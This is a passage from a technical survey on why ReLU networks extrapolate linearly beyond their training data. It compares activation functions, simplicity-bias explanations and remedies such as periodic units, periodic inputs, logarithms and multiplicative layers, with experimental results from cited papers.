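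### Tasks where the ReLU's preference hurts

If the preference comes from the activation function, a different one might suit some tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned one from data. They represented the activation function as a line through about 50 points between −5 and 5 and adjusted their heights. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop changed the activation function to improve accuracy on data not used in the inner loop.

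Each learned activation consists of straight pieces, so a larger ReLU network could compute the same functions as the new networks on any bounded range. The learned activations changed how easily training finds those functions.

| Task | Result with learned activations, compared with ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four standard sets) | almost no gain |
| Predicting the class number of an image as a quantity | clear gains in accuracy |
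| 16 sets of tabular data | closed the gap to decision trees |
| Addition with remainder after division by 27 | about 10 times faster to learn |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, one activation for all | average score of 61.5% against 19.9% |

The scores in the last row are fractions of the best accuracy or learning speed on each task. Activations learned on one algorithmic task also helped on the others, with an average score of 54 per cent, so they were not specialised only to their own data. For image classification, a search that began with the ReLU ended with a function close to the GELU, so people had apparently already found a nearly optimal activation for images by trial and error.

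The gains generally came with more complex functions, but on some tabular datasets accuracy peaked at low complexity, and ReLU networks did quite well there. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much the output rises and falls along straight paths between training examples. A steep straight line scores high on this measure, although the total variation of its slope is zero.

They also tested data that allow two different rules. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photo from CIFAR-10, and either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy on the photos alone was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. One learned activation function made the network rely more on the photo, and another made it rely more on the digit. With long enough training, though, the network came to rely mainly on the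 digit again, so the activation function didn't fully determine which half it used. These experiments used small MLPs, and larger architectures may already contain components that weaken the bias towards simple functions.

### Functions on which the measures disagree

On random networks, the measures mostly rise and fall together, but it is easy to write down functions on which they don't. The table compares five functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The number of pieces is how many straight segments, joining points on the curve, are needed to stay within 0.01 of it.

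| Function | Straight pieces | Total variation of the slope | Main frequencies | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | low | short |
| sin 2πx | about 17 | 25 | 1 | short |
| sin 100πx | about 850 | 62,832 | 50 | short |
| Ramp from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 | 3 | 2,000 | spread widely | short |
| Ten equal-width pieces with random heights between 0 and 1, to 15 digits | 10 | about 52 on average | mostly below 5 | long |

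The straight line is simple by every measure. The fast sine wave has a formula of a few characters, but a ReLU network needs hundreds of kinks to follow it on this interval and would need infinitely many on the entire number line. The function with random heights has few kinks, small changes of slope and low frequencies, but its description contains 165 random digits. The ramp has only two kinks, but they are so large that its slope has 40 times the total variation of the random function's slope.

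An estimate of description length can be far from the true value. The first million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program prints them, but Lempel–Ziv gives a high estimate because it finds no useful repetition in them.

Parity is a standard example of a function that is easy to describe and hard to learn. It is 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one of those bits changes the answer, so parity is about as high-frequency as a function of those bits can be. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which standard networks learned parities of k bits out of n in roughly n^O(k) steps, so each additional bit multiplies the training time. It also cites a 2026 finding that transformers are so biased towards simple functions that they fail to learn some noisy datasets of this kind.

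Small weights and few kinks can conflict too. Take two examples, (−3, 1) and (3, 1). The constant function 1 fits them with no kinks, but it isn't the cheapest fit if the weight penalty includes the biases. It has a penalty of 1, while

f(x) = 0.1 max(0, 3x + 1) + 0.1 max(0, 1 − 3x)

has a penalty of 0.63 once each unit's weights are balanced. This function also passes through both examples, but it has kinks at −1/3 and 1/3 and drops to 0.2 between them. Liang and colleagues work out where the kinks lie after noisy training with weight decay on symmetric pairs of examples like this one. They prove that when the two targets are equal, the learned function is symmetric about the origin.

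## Does the preference for simple functions explain the linear tails?

The statement that ReLU networks have linear tails combines three facts. Every tail eventually becomes exactly straight, most trained networks are already nearly straight a short way past the last training example, and each tail settles to a particular slope, such as 5 for the six-unit network that follows x² on [−3, 3]. A preference for simple functions might explain one of these facts without explaining the others.

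The strongest argument for the simplicity explanation is that the training examples don't determine the tail, yet training keeps producing a simple one, so something in training must favour simple functions. The least-curvature rule that Jin and Montúfar proved for very wide networks expresses this idea mathematically. They also prove that, with one input, the function that training adds to the untrained network has no curvature beyond the outermost examples. On this account, the tail is straight because a bend there would add curvature without improving the fit.

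### Straight in the end

Every finite ReLU network, even the zigzag network, has tails that eventually become linear. The architecture therefore fully explains the eventual linearity, and a preference for simple functions adds nothing to the explanation because there are no alternatives to choose from.

### What the gradient does outside the data

A ReLU network doesn't have to become linear close to the training range, since its kinks can lie anywhere. Rocha and colleagues explain why it does so without appealing to a preference for simple functions. They argue that there are no examples outside the training range to make the network form more pieces, so the outermost piece continues. The gradient shows how far this explanation is right.

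Take a network with one input and a unit a · max(0, wx + b) whose kink lies outside the data. Let rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be the error at example j, and define two averages,

Q = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ and P = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ.

If the unit is off at every example, the loss doesn't respond to any of its weights. If it is on at every example, it computes the line a(wx + b) there, and the average squared error responds to its three weights at these rates:

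- for a, 2(wP + bQ)
- for w, 2aP
- for b, 2aQ

If a unit is active on every example and its kink lies outside the data, it has the same gradient as a unit with no ReLU. That gradient depends on the errors only through their average and linear trend, and it doesn't depend on what the unit does beyond the data. If the kink lies between two examples, the gradient sums only the errors on one side of it, so the sum changes whenever the kink passes an example. Training can therefore favor one kink position over another only inside the data.

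Training can still move kinks that lie outside the data. Suppose the examples are y = x² at the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3 and the network outputs zero at first. Then Q = −4 and P = 0. For the unit max(0, 4 − x), the loss falls at a rate of 8 as b rises, so one gradient step with step size 0.01 moves the kink from 4 to 4.08. The step raises b because the predictions are too low on average, and this also moves the kink. Once the errors average zero and have no linear trend, every unit whose kink lies outside the data stops changing.

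Jin and Montúfar's theorem turns out to rest on the same cancellation. In their setting, training the output weights alone gives nearly the same function as training everything. The output weight of each unit then changes by an amount proportional to Σⱼ λⱼ max(0, wxⱼ + b), where λⱼ accumulates the errors at example j over the course of training. They also leave a straight line ux + v out of the cost, like a free linear unit, and this requires Σⱼ λⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ = 0. For a unit that is on at every example, the change is therefore proportional to

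w Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ + b Σⱼ λⱼ = 0.

So the added function is straight outside the data because no unit with a kink there has changed. Saying that training adds the least curved function and saying that those units receive no training signal are two ways of describing the same calculation. Without the free line, the two sums may not be zero. Units with kinks outside the data then account for part of the average height or trend, and training adds bends there. That is why the slope of the average kernel-regime network rose by a quarter beyond the last example of the rescaled parabola.

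If an untrained network has bends outside the data, a preference for simple functions should remove them during training, but the gradient cannot. The theorem supports the gradient explanation, because these bends survive training in the kernel regime. Jin and Montúfar avoid such bends in their experiments by pairing starting units that cancel, so that the untrained network outputs zero everywhere.

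Weight decay is the exception, since it slowly shrinks the weights of even those units that no training example activates. Here a preference does straighten the tail, but it is a preference for small weights.

Training can also simplify the function within the range of the data while adding bends to its tails. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) tracks the kinks of trained networks at different learning rates and measures how far each lies from the nearest example. It finds, somewhat surprisingly, that training may make a network sparse by pushing kinks outside the range of the data, so that those units output zero on every example. Such a unit still switches on just beyond the data, so its kink bends the tail by an amount that depends on the weights the unit had when the kink left the data. The gradient cannot bring the kink back.

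Early straightening therefore depends mostly on two things other than a preference for simple functions. Training builds bends only among the examples, because that is the only place where errors on one side of a kink differ from errors on the other. The usual starting weights, at the usual scales, also put little bending outside the data.

### Changing only the activation function

If a general preference for simple functions caused the linear tails, changing the activation function while keeping the same data and training method should leave the tails mostly unchanged.

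In 2020, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* compared networks with tanh, cosine and quadratic (z²) units on four kinds of target: sums of tanh functions, sums of cosines, quadratic functions and linear functions. Each training set had 20,000 examples. The networks extrapolated well when their units resembled the target. For example, tanh networks extrapolated well on tanh targets but not on the others.

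The details slightly qualify the finding that networks extrapolate well when their activation function matches the target. The tanh networks were trained on inputs from −100 to 100, where a single tanh is within 0.005 of its final value for 97 per cent of inputs, so the training data already included the plateau. The paper notes that these networks needed a wide training range to succeed. Quadratic units worked on quadratic targets only with one hidden layer. With three hidden layers, the network computes a polynomial of degree 8, and a leftover term of 0.001x⁸ is at most 0.001 on the training range [−1, 1] but adds 391 at x = 5, where x² is 25. Cosine networks were so hard to train that the comparison leaves out those that fitted their training data badly.

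Ziyin and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They sampled x, tanh x, sin x and x² between −5 and 5, left a gap between −1 and 1, and trained 21 networks for each case. The outputs of the ReLU networks diverged to infinity, while those of the tanh networks levelled off.

The 2026 comparison by Rocha and colleagues isolates the effect of the activation function more cleanly, because all three of their networks fitted x² almost exactly on [−3, 3]. Beyond the data, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, the sigmoid network levelled off, and the GELU network grew on both sides, with tail slopes of +5.50 and −5.93. The GELU network gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while x² is 40,000 at both.

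A GELU network can grow on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other. Two units with opposite input weights add up to x · erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, which runs from −1 to 1, so their sum grows like |x| in both directions. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, and 14 of them had both positive and negative input weights and diverged on both sides. In the remaining network, which fitted the data worst among those of its width, every input weight ended up positive, so its left tail flattened to a constant.

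For tanh and sigmoid networks with one input, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output approaches a constant exponentially fast. Each first-layer unit receives a number that grows in proportion to x, so its output closes in on its limit exponentially, and later layers pass on this near-constancy. The bound has the form

|f(x) − f∞| ≤ C e^(−κ(x − b)),

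where b is the edge of the data and C and κ depend on the weights. Their informal summary places the convergence at the border of the training domain, which is too strong. The unit tanh(0.1x) is still 24 per cent short of its limit at x = 10.

| Units, in one hidden layer with one input | What the network does far from the data |
|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU | a straight line on each side, with separate slopes |
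| tanh, sigmoid | a constant on each side |
| z² | one parabola |
| cosine | a sum of waves that never dies out |
| Snake, z + sin²(az)/a | a sum of waves around a line with the same slope on both sides |

Rocha and colleagues conclude that the activation alone determines how the function continues, regardless of the target's shape. This is true of the form of the tails, but their slopes, 5.50 and −5.93, depend on the parabola used as the target. The same 64 units trained on −x² would be expected to slope the other way.

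### Does the activation decide what counts as simple?

These experiments refute the simplicity explanation if simplicity depends only on the function. Three networks fitted the same examples about equally well but extrapolated in three different ways, and the three extrapolations can't all be the simplest under a measure that doesn't depend on the network.

A defender of this explanation can reply that simplicity is relative to the network, so a function is simple if the network's units can produce it easily. A theorem by Jin and Montúfar supports this reply. It extends their result to other activation functions and shows that the penalty depends on the activation. Differentiating the ReLU twice gives a single spike, so for ReLU networks the penalty falls on the second derivative and straight lines incur none. The function ½ max(0, z)² must be differentiated three times to give a spike, so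 with that activation the penalty falls on the third derivative and parabolas incur none either.

The tails change accordingly. A squared unit that is on at every example computes a parabola there, and with parabolas free the same cancellation as before leaves it unchanged. Fitted to x² at −3, 0 and 3, such a network gives exactly x² everywhere, including 900 at x = 30. A ReLU network with evenly spread starting kinks gives 130.5. Both runs follow the same rule, "add the function with the smallest penalty". (The extension covers only activations for which scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by a fixed power of it, so it leaves out tanh and GELU.)

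The reply is correct, but it weakens the simplicity explanation considerably, because the activation now explains the form of the tail and the word "simple" adds nothing to the table above. A preference for functions that are simple relative to the network can still explain things the activation doesn't determine, such as where the last bend is and how steep the tail is.

The preference for simple functions in untrained networks isn't enough to explain the linear tails. Teney and colleagues measured the simplicity of their random networks only on inputs between −1 and 1. On that range, a tanh network with small weights is almost a straight line, much like many ReLU networks. Further out, the tanh network levels off, whereas a ReLU network eventually becomes linear.

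### How a sine wave should continue

Different measures of simplicity lead to different predictions for periodic functions. Suppose the examples cover three full periods of sin x. The shortest description of the data is the formula itself, so a preference for short descriptions predicts that the wave continues. Dakhmouche and Gorji propose a related measure, the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation that the function satisfies. A straight line satisfies y″ = 0 and a sine wave satisfies y″ = −y, which is hardly longer, so their measure also favours continuing the wave.

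Measured by the total variation of the slope, a straight tail is simpler than a continued sine wave, because each further period of sin x adds 4 and a straight tail adds nothing. Frequency measures can't settle the comparison by themselves, because they describe a function on a fixed interval and a longer interval would have to be chosen first. The linear tails of ReLU networks are therefore the simpler choice under the one measure that comes directly from the size of ReLU weights.

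If the linear tails came only from a preference for functions that are simple to build from the network's own units, networks with suitable units should be able to extrapolate periodic functions. Ziyin and colleagues designed the Snake unit in the table for this purpose. With a = 1, one Snake unit applied to x plus another applied to −x equals 2 sin² x, or 1 − cos 2x, so two units produce an exact wave on the entire line. They prove that wide enough Snake networks can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function everywhere. In their 2020 experiment, a Snake network continued sin x with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. They preferred Snake to plain sine units, which are hard to train because shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, creating infinitely many local minima.

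Later work was less encouraging. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) followed the same training set-up with 128 Snake units and 30 runs. Training often drove the frequency as high as it could and missed the solutions that match the target's waves. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function. In these cases a simple, correct continuation existed, but gradient descent didn't find it.

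Dakhmouche and Gorji changed the architecture but kept the activation. They summed sigmoid subnetworks of different depths, which lowered the mean squared error beyond the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On a tanh target, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, it fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. Since all the units are still sigmoid, the combined network must eventually level off too.

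### An economic model in which the flat solution is right

The best evidence that training selects small solutions outside the usual curve-fitting tests comes from economics. Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024), in *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, used networks to solve models in which today's values depend on expectations about the distant future. In the simplest, the price p(t) of an asset equals its current dividend y(t) plus the discounted price one period later:

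p(t) = y(t) + βp(t + 1), with β = 0.9.

This equation has infinitely many solutions. One is the price that the dividends justify, and the others add a bubble ζβ^(−t) of any size ζ > 0, which grows by 11 per cent each period. Economists rule out the bubbles with an extra condition on the infinitely distant future. Kahou and colleagues left out that condition and trained networks with four hidden layers of 128 tanh units, about 50,000 parameters, to satisfy the equation at t = 0, 1, …, 29.

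When dividends settle down, at least the middle 80 per cent of 100 networks with different random starts came within 0.1 per cent of the bubble-free price up to t = 10. The training loss cannot explain this, because a bubble with ζ = 0.1 also satisfies all thirty equations exactly, even though it would put the price 2.4 too high at t = 30, when the correct price is about 1. Kahou and colleagues argue that training leans away from functions that explode because it favours small derivatives and those functions have large ones.

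Part of the flatness arises because a tanh network's output is bounded, so it cannot follow a bubble forever, whichever solution training favors. Within the thirty training periods, however, the networks could have followed a bubble and did not. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which solution training selects, but weak evidence about the shape of the tail.

The method works because economists happen to reject the same functions that a preference for small norms rules out. If the true price contained a bubble, the thirty equations would hold just as well, but training would probably still return the price without one. The method needs help even with ordinary growth, so when dividends grew by 2 per cent per period, Kahou and colleagues multiplied the network by a factor exp(φt) and let training adjust φ. In a growth model with the same factor, the learned growth rates tended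 to fall below the true 2 per cent. With a linear factor instead, the solution was accurate early on but drifted from the truth later.

The choice of variable matters as well. Their growth model has one sensible path and another on which capital grows to 10 or 20 times the sensible level while consumption falls to zero. The bad path is much steeper than the good one when described by its capital, and networks that learned capital avoided it. The two paths are about equally steep when described by consumption, and networks that learned consumption as a function of capital consistently found the bad one. So whether a solution is flat depends on how the problem is described, much as a straight tail is simple only for particular units.

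### What is left for simplicity to explain

A preference for simple functions matters most for the slope of the tail, because neither the examples nor the architecture determines it. Two preferences predict the slope quite precisely. A preference for small weights predicts that the tail follows the line through the last two examples when the data change direction, as they do on a full parabola. In the kernel regime, a preference for small weighted curvature predicts a spline whose tail slope one can calculate.

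The weighting in the second case is far from a detail. Jin and Montúfar prove that a suitable distribution of starting weights can produce practically any weighting ζ. For the parabola's examples at −3, 0 and 3, with a symmetric ζ, a free line and an untrained network that outputs zero, the tail slope works out as

9 ∫ ζ(x)(3 − x) dx / ∫ ζ(x)(3 − x)² dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 3. If the starting kinks bunch up around 0, the slope is close to 3. If they are evenly spread, it is 4.5. Bunched around ±1.5 they give 6, the parabola's own slope at the edge, and around ±2 they give 9. The same data and the same rule of least weighted curvature can produce any slope above 3.

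The length of training also affects the slope. Stopping early is roughly equivalent to allowing some error in exchange for less curvature. With ζ = 1 everywhere, the slope for the same three examples becomes 4.5/(1 + 1/(3τ)), where τ is the number of steps multiplied by a rescaled step size. This gives 2.25 at τ = 1/3 and 4.05 at τ = 3. The tail is straight beyond the last example at every stage of training, so its straightness and its slope have separate causes.

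These preferences also don't always favour the function a person would call simplest, since a preference for small weights alone can favour a bent fit to perfectly linear data. A bias towards simple functions therefore doesn't explain why the network becomes linear far enough from the data. It explains why the network straightens close to the data only where weight decay or small starting weights remove stray bends. It does explain much of the slope, if "simple" means easy for a given network to reach from its starting weights.

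## What happens when the target curves, grows fast or repeats?

Suppose a straight tail starts as well as it can. At the edge b of the data, it has the target's exact height g(b) and its exact slope g′(b). Past b the target can go on bending while the tail can't. At a point u, the two slopes therefore differ by the integral of g″(s) from b to u. Adding up this difference from b to x gives the error:

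g(x) − tail(x) = ∫ (x − s) g″(s) ds, from s = b to s = x.

A bend at s changes the height at x in proportion to the distance between them, which is why the factor x − s appears. For y = x², g″ is 2 everywhere and the error is (x − b)². A trained network usually also gets the slope at the edge slightly wrong, and a slope error of δ adds δ(x − b). For the parabola with its edge at 3 and δ = 1, the slope error adds 27 at x = 30, compared with 729 from the bending.

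| Target | Edge of the data | Input | Tangent at the edge gives | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 3 | 6 | 27 | 36 |
| x² | 3 | 30 | 171 | 900 |
| eˣ | 3 | 6 | 80 | 403 |
| eˣ | 3 | 10 | 161 | 22,026 |
| √x | 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.16 |
| √x | 4 | 100 | 26 | 10 |
| sin x | 2π | 10π | 25.1 | 0 |
| sin x | 5π/2 | 10π | 1 | 0 |

For eˣ, the tangent is less than 1 per cent of the correct value by x = 10. The square root bends downwards, so its tangent is too high. Beyond x = 36, repeating the last known value, 2, would be more accurate than following the tangent.

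For the sine, the tangent's error depends on where the data stop. If they stop at 2π, where the curve rises with slope 1, the error grows without limit. If they stop at 5π/2, where the curve peaks, the tangent is flat and its error never exceeds 2.

### Errors of trained networks

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) measured these errors for linear targets and for the target families in its straightness tests. For the curved targets and the L1 norm, training inputs extended to 0.5 or 1 and test inputs to 2, 5 or 10. The researchers chose the point in training with the lowest error on held-out data from the training region, so this choice couldn't favour networks that extrapolated well.

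The ReLU networks did badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They got the L1 norm right with suitable training settings and linear functions right with most settings. This agrees with the formula, since the integral is zero for a target that is straight along every ray outside the data.

The errors are percentages of the correct value, so they are hard to compare across targets. With the edge at x = 1, a perfect tangent to x² is 81 per cent too low at x = 10 and can never be more than 100 per cent too low. A perfect tangent to √x is 74 per cent too high at x = 10, and its percentage error grows without limit as x increases. Cosines pass through zero, and near those points even a small error is a huge percentage.

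The soil consolidation test in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* shows how far a real tail can be from the tangent. The ground under a new building settles by

S(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres

after t years. The networks had 20 measurements from the first two years, by which time the ground has settled by 63 mm. At year 10 the correct figure is 99.3 mm and the tangent gives 210 mm, but the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm. Its average slope after year 2 was therefore about 28 mm a year, which is the true curve's slope shortly after year 1. A network with few straight pieces could easily end up there. One line joining the curve's values at 0.4 and 2 years has this slope and is never more than 4.5 mm from the curve in between, while the trained networks had typical errors of 2 to 3 mm.

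| Continuation after year 2 | At year 10 | Typical error, years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | about 290 mm | 104 mm |
| Tangent at year 2 | 210 mm | 57 mm |
| tanh and sigmoid networks | 60 to 61 mm | 32 mm |
| No further settlement | 63 mm | 29 mm |

The tanh and sigmoid networks did better than the ReLU network, but no better than assuming that the ground stops moving. They predicted slightly less settlement at year 10 than had already occurred by year 2.

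### What more units and more data can do

Between two kinks a distance h apart, the network is a straight line. If the line meets the target g at both kinks, the error at a distance u from one of them is about ½|g″|u(h − u). It is largest in the middle, at about h²|g″|/8. Shifting the line towards the curve by half of that makes the error equal in the middle and at the ends, so the smallest possible maximum error is about h²|g″|/16. Doubling the number of kinks halves h, which cuts the error within the data by a factor of four.

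Trained networks don't reach this limit. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks of eight different widths on x² and found that each one's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best function with the same number of pieces. With d inputs, the pieces must be small in every direction, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10 pieces with one input and 100 million with eight.

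Adding kinks barely reduces the error far outside the data. Halving the width of the linear pieces from 1 to ½ lowers the error on the parabola from 0.25 to 0.06 within the data, but only from 756 to 742.5 at x = 30. Of that 742.5, 729 comes from the parabola's bending between 3 and 30, where the network has no examples, so adding units can't remove it.

Collecting data over a wider range does help, because it moves the edge. It is also the one remedy that assumes nothing about the target's shape. The price depends on how much the target bends. Staying within a small error ε takes roughly

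∫ √(|g″(x)| / 8ε) dx

straight pieces over the range. With ε = 0.01, the square root needs only about 12 pieces to get from 4 to 100. A sine needs 17 for every period. The exponential needs about 25 from 0 to 3 and about 1,040 from 0 to 10.

### Why the data can't choose the remedy

The other remedies replace the straight tail with a different continuation, but you usually can't tell from the data which continuation is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x on [−π, π] with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. The two differ by at most 0.007 on that interval, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

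They prove a limit on how well any method can tell two such candidates apart. Suppose n measurements contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square difference between the candidates over the data is ε. For at least one of the two, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(√n ε/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 1,000 measurements and σ = 0.1, the limit is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random.

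The limit disappears when there is little noise or a lot of data. Aguilar and colleagues point out that it rules nothing out in three of their own experiments. The experiment on the sine and its polynomial had no noise. But a network that could in principle tell the candidates apart may still follow the wrong one outside the training data.

### Periodic units and periodic inputs

Far from the training data, a ReLU network approaches a line and a tanh network approaches a constant, so neither can continue a wave. Units with the same shape as the target help, as tanh units did on tanh targets. In one test, Ziyin and colleagues used their periodic unit Snake, z + sin²(az)/a, to model a person's body temperature from 25 readings taken over ten days. The ReLU and tanh networks predicted a temperature above 39 °C twenty days later. The Snake network's predictions stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C,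 with a peak around 4 p.m. and a low around 4 a.m., although there were no readings between midnight and 8 a.m.

The result is less convincing for the stock market. A Snake network trained on a US share index from 1995 to January 2020 had the lowest error over the next four months, 0.0089 against 0.0113 for a ReLU network. But the network, which was built to continue cycles, also predicted a recession lasting until early 2022. US share prices reached new records by August 2020 and kept rising through 2021.

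A periodic unit also needs roughly the right frequency. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values of a between 5 and 50 for periodic tasks and 0.5 otherwise, so a person has to decide which kind of task it is. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* tested what happens in 2022 when training has to find the period. The targets were combinations of sine, square, sawtooth and other waves, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The networks saw five periods on each side of zero and had to continue to ten. (For comparison, predicting zero for a full-height sine gives a mean squared error of 0.5.)

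| Model | Mean squared error beyond the data |
|---|---|
| Snake units, trainable frequency | 0.391 |
| Snake units, fixed frequency | 0.375 |
| Sine units | 0.209 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), which predicts each value from the preceding ones | 0.071 |
| Best search over many guessed periods | 0.046 |

The search starts with eight small networks, each with its own guess p at the period. Each network divides the input x by p and keeps only the remainder, so an ordinary ReLU network only has to fit one period. The search then picks new guesses between the best ones, and repeats this for ten generations. This took only 12 to 15 per cent longer than training a Snake network with fixed frequencies. But the true periods and the guesses all lay between 0.5 and 1.

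Ziyin and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with recurrent networks doing worse than Snake on a noisy sine. They tested a simple recurrent network on a single wave, so the broader 2022 comparison is probably more reliable.

When the period is known, the simplest remedy is to change the input instead of the units. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin x over [−π, π] and tested it up to 3π. Its average error was 156 per cent of the target's average size. The same network with sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3 per cent. Both inputs repeat every 2π, so every test point has the same inputs as a point in the training range.

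*FAN* (2024) builds periodic terms into a network's layers and reports strong extrapolation on periodic tasks where the predictions of existing networks diverge. In this and similar designs, training has to find the frequencies, and later evidence suggests that it often misses the right one. Aguilar and colleagues gave three kinds of sequence model a task in which the correct label repeats every 64, 256 or 512 positions. With the exact sine and cosine of the position as inputs, the models made errors on at most 0.2 per cent of later positions on average. With every other description of the position, including sines with learned frequencies, the error rate was between 5.5 and 99 per cent.

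*Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) represents the input x as binary digits, each of which alternates between 0 and 1 as x increases. The tests use sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with about the first 70 per cent used for training. The same network given x as a plain number couldn't fit the waves even within the training range, so it is a weak baseline. The encoding also covers only a fixed interval, and inputs above 0.75 begin with two 1s, a combination that never occurs in training.

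### Networks that multiply

Adding up ReLU units can't produce a curve that stays curved, but multiplying them can. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, study networks in which each layer multiplies its units, one by one, with those of the layer before. (The Hadamard product is this element-by-element multiplication.) With N such factors and no biases, scaling the input by t scales every factor by t, so

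f(tx) = tᴺ · f(x).

Wu and colleagues prove that a network with products, in the kernel regime, extrapolates along each direction as a polynomial of degree at most N. In their experiments, such a network came close to the cubic x³ + x² − 10x + 5 beyond its data, while a plain ReLU network continued in a straight line. The product network also curved outside the data when trained on cos 2x, but any polynomial except a constant eventually moves far away from a wave.

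They also state that a network of degree 2 recovers any quadratic form exactly if the examples include a unit step forwards and backwards along each axis. This condition can't be enough, because x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² have the same values at all those points, so training on them gives the same network for both. In their experiment on x₁² + x₂², the network succeeded when the examples covered all directions and failed when both coordinates were always positive.

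In another test, networks learned to add two handwritten digits from 90 of the 100 possible pairs and were tested on the other ten. Using products raised accuracy on the held-out pairs from 44 to 55 per cent in fully connected networks and from 62 to 83 per cent in convolutional ones. Those pairs were new combinations of familiar digits, so the test doesn't measure extrapolation to larger numbers.

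The theory becomes impractical at high degree. The proof that a finite network behaves like the kernel requires a width of at least 2^(4N − 2) times a logarithmic factor, where N is the degree. Wu and colleagues call the bound reasonable because networks in practice have a degree of at most 15, but at degree 15 it already requires more than 10¹⁷ units.

The number of weights is a smaller problem. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each extra degree multiplies the number of coefficients in a general polynomial, so with 100 inputs the cubic terms alone need a million per output. If the polynomial is written as products of a few weighted sums, the number of weights grows only in proportion to the degree or its square.

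As with quadratic units, stacking layers multiplies their degrees. Ten layers of degree 2 give a polynomial of degree 1,024, whose highest-degree term can grow by a factor of about 26,600 between x = 1 and x = 1.01. Chrysos and colleagues note that practitioners often put activation functions between the products to make training stable. Some products still become linear far from the origin. A gated linear unit, for example, multiplies a weighted sum by a sigmoid of another weighted sum. Along most directions the sigmoid eventually gets so close to 0 or 1 that the unit is practically linear.

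### Logarithms

Taking logarithms of both variables turns a power law y = cxᵏ into a straight line, since ln y = ln c + k ln x. For an exponential, taking the logarithm of y alone is enough. A network that extrapolates linearly can then continue either curve correctly, provided that the target has the assumed form and the values being logged are positive. Logarithms also let a network multiply, because ab = exp(ln a + ln b), and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* describes earlier work that builds the logarithm and exponential into the architecture.

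Aguilar and colleagues tested this on x² and 4^(x − 1), which are hard to tell apart between x = 1 and x = 2. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144, respectively. The training data had noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tests covered inputs from 2 to 10.

| Data from x² | Average error, as a share of the target's average size |
|---|---|
| Network without logarithms | 85% |
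| Network, logarithms of x and y | 83% |
| Straight line, logarithms of x and y | 3.2% |
| Straight line, logarithm of y only | more than 9,999% |

The last row assumes an exponential when the target is a power law. Even with the correct assumption, extrapolation is much riskier for exponentials, where the straight line had an error of 13 per cent. In an extrapolation from x = 2 to x = 10, an error of 0.1 in a power law's exponent changes the prediction by a factor of 1.17, while an error of 0.1 in an exponential's growth rate changes it by a factor of 2.2.

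Taking logarithms hardly helped the network. A constant output of 4 would have an error of 90 per cent, so the network probably levelled off instead of continuing the line. A ReLU network whose tail was already straight in logarithmic coordinates would have continued a power law.

Taking logarithms worked well on a real problem with a known law. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to a^1.5 M^(−0.5), where a is the size of the orbit and M is the mass of the star. Aguilar and colleagues fitted 1,881 planets with small orbits and predicted 481 with larger ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 and had an error of 3.8 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a network trained on the original numbers. But astronomers often use this law to calculate the size of an orbit from its period, so the result tests the method more than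 it tests the law.

### Remedies that keep the same units

Dakhmouche and Gorji sum sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. Each subnetwork satisfies a differential equation whose order depends on its size, and a mixture of orders should produce more kinds of behaviour. They compared this sum with a standard network on four functions and on electricity data.

| Target | Standard network, mean squared error beyond the data | Mixed depths |
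|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Electricity, forecast window 0.79 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Electricity, window 1.57 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| Electricity, window 2.36 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
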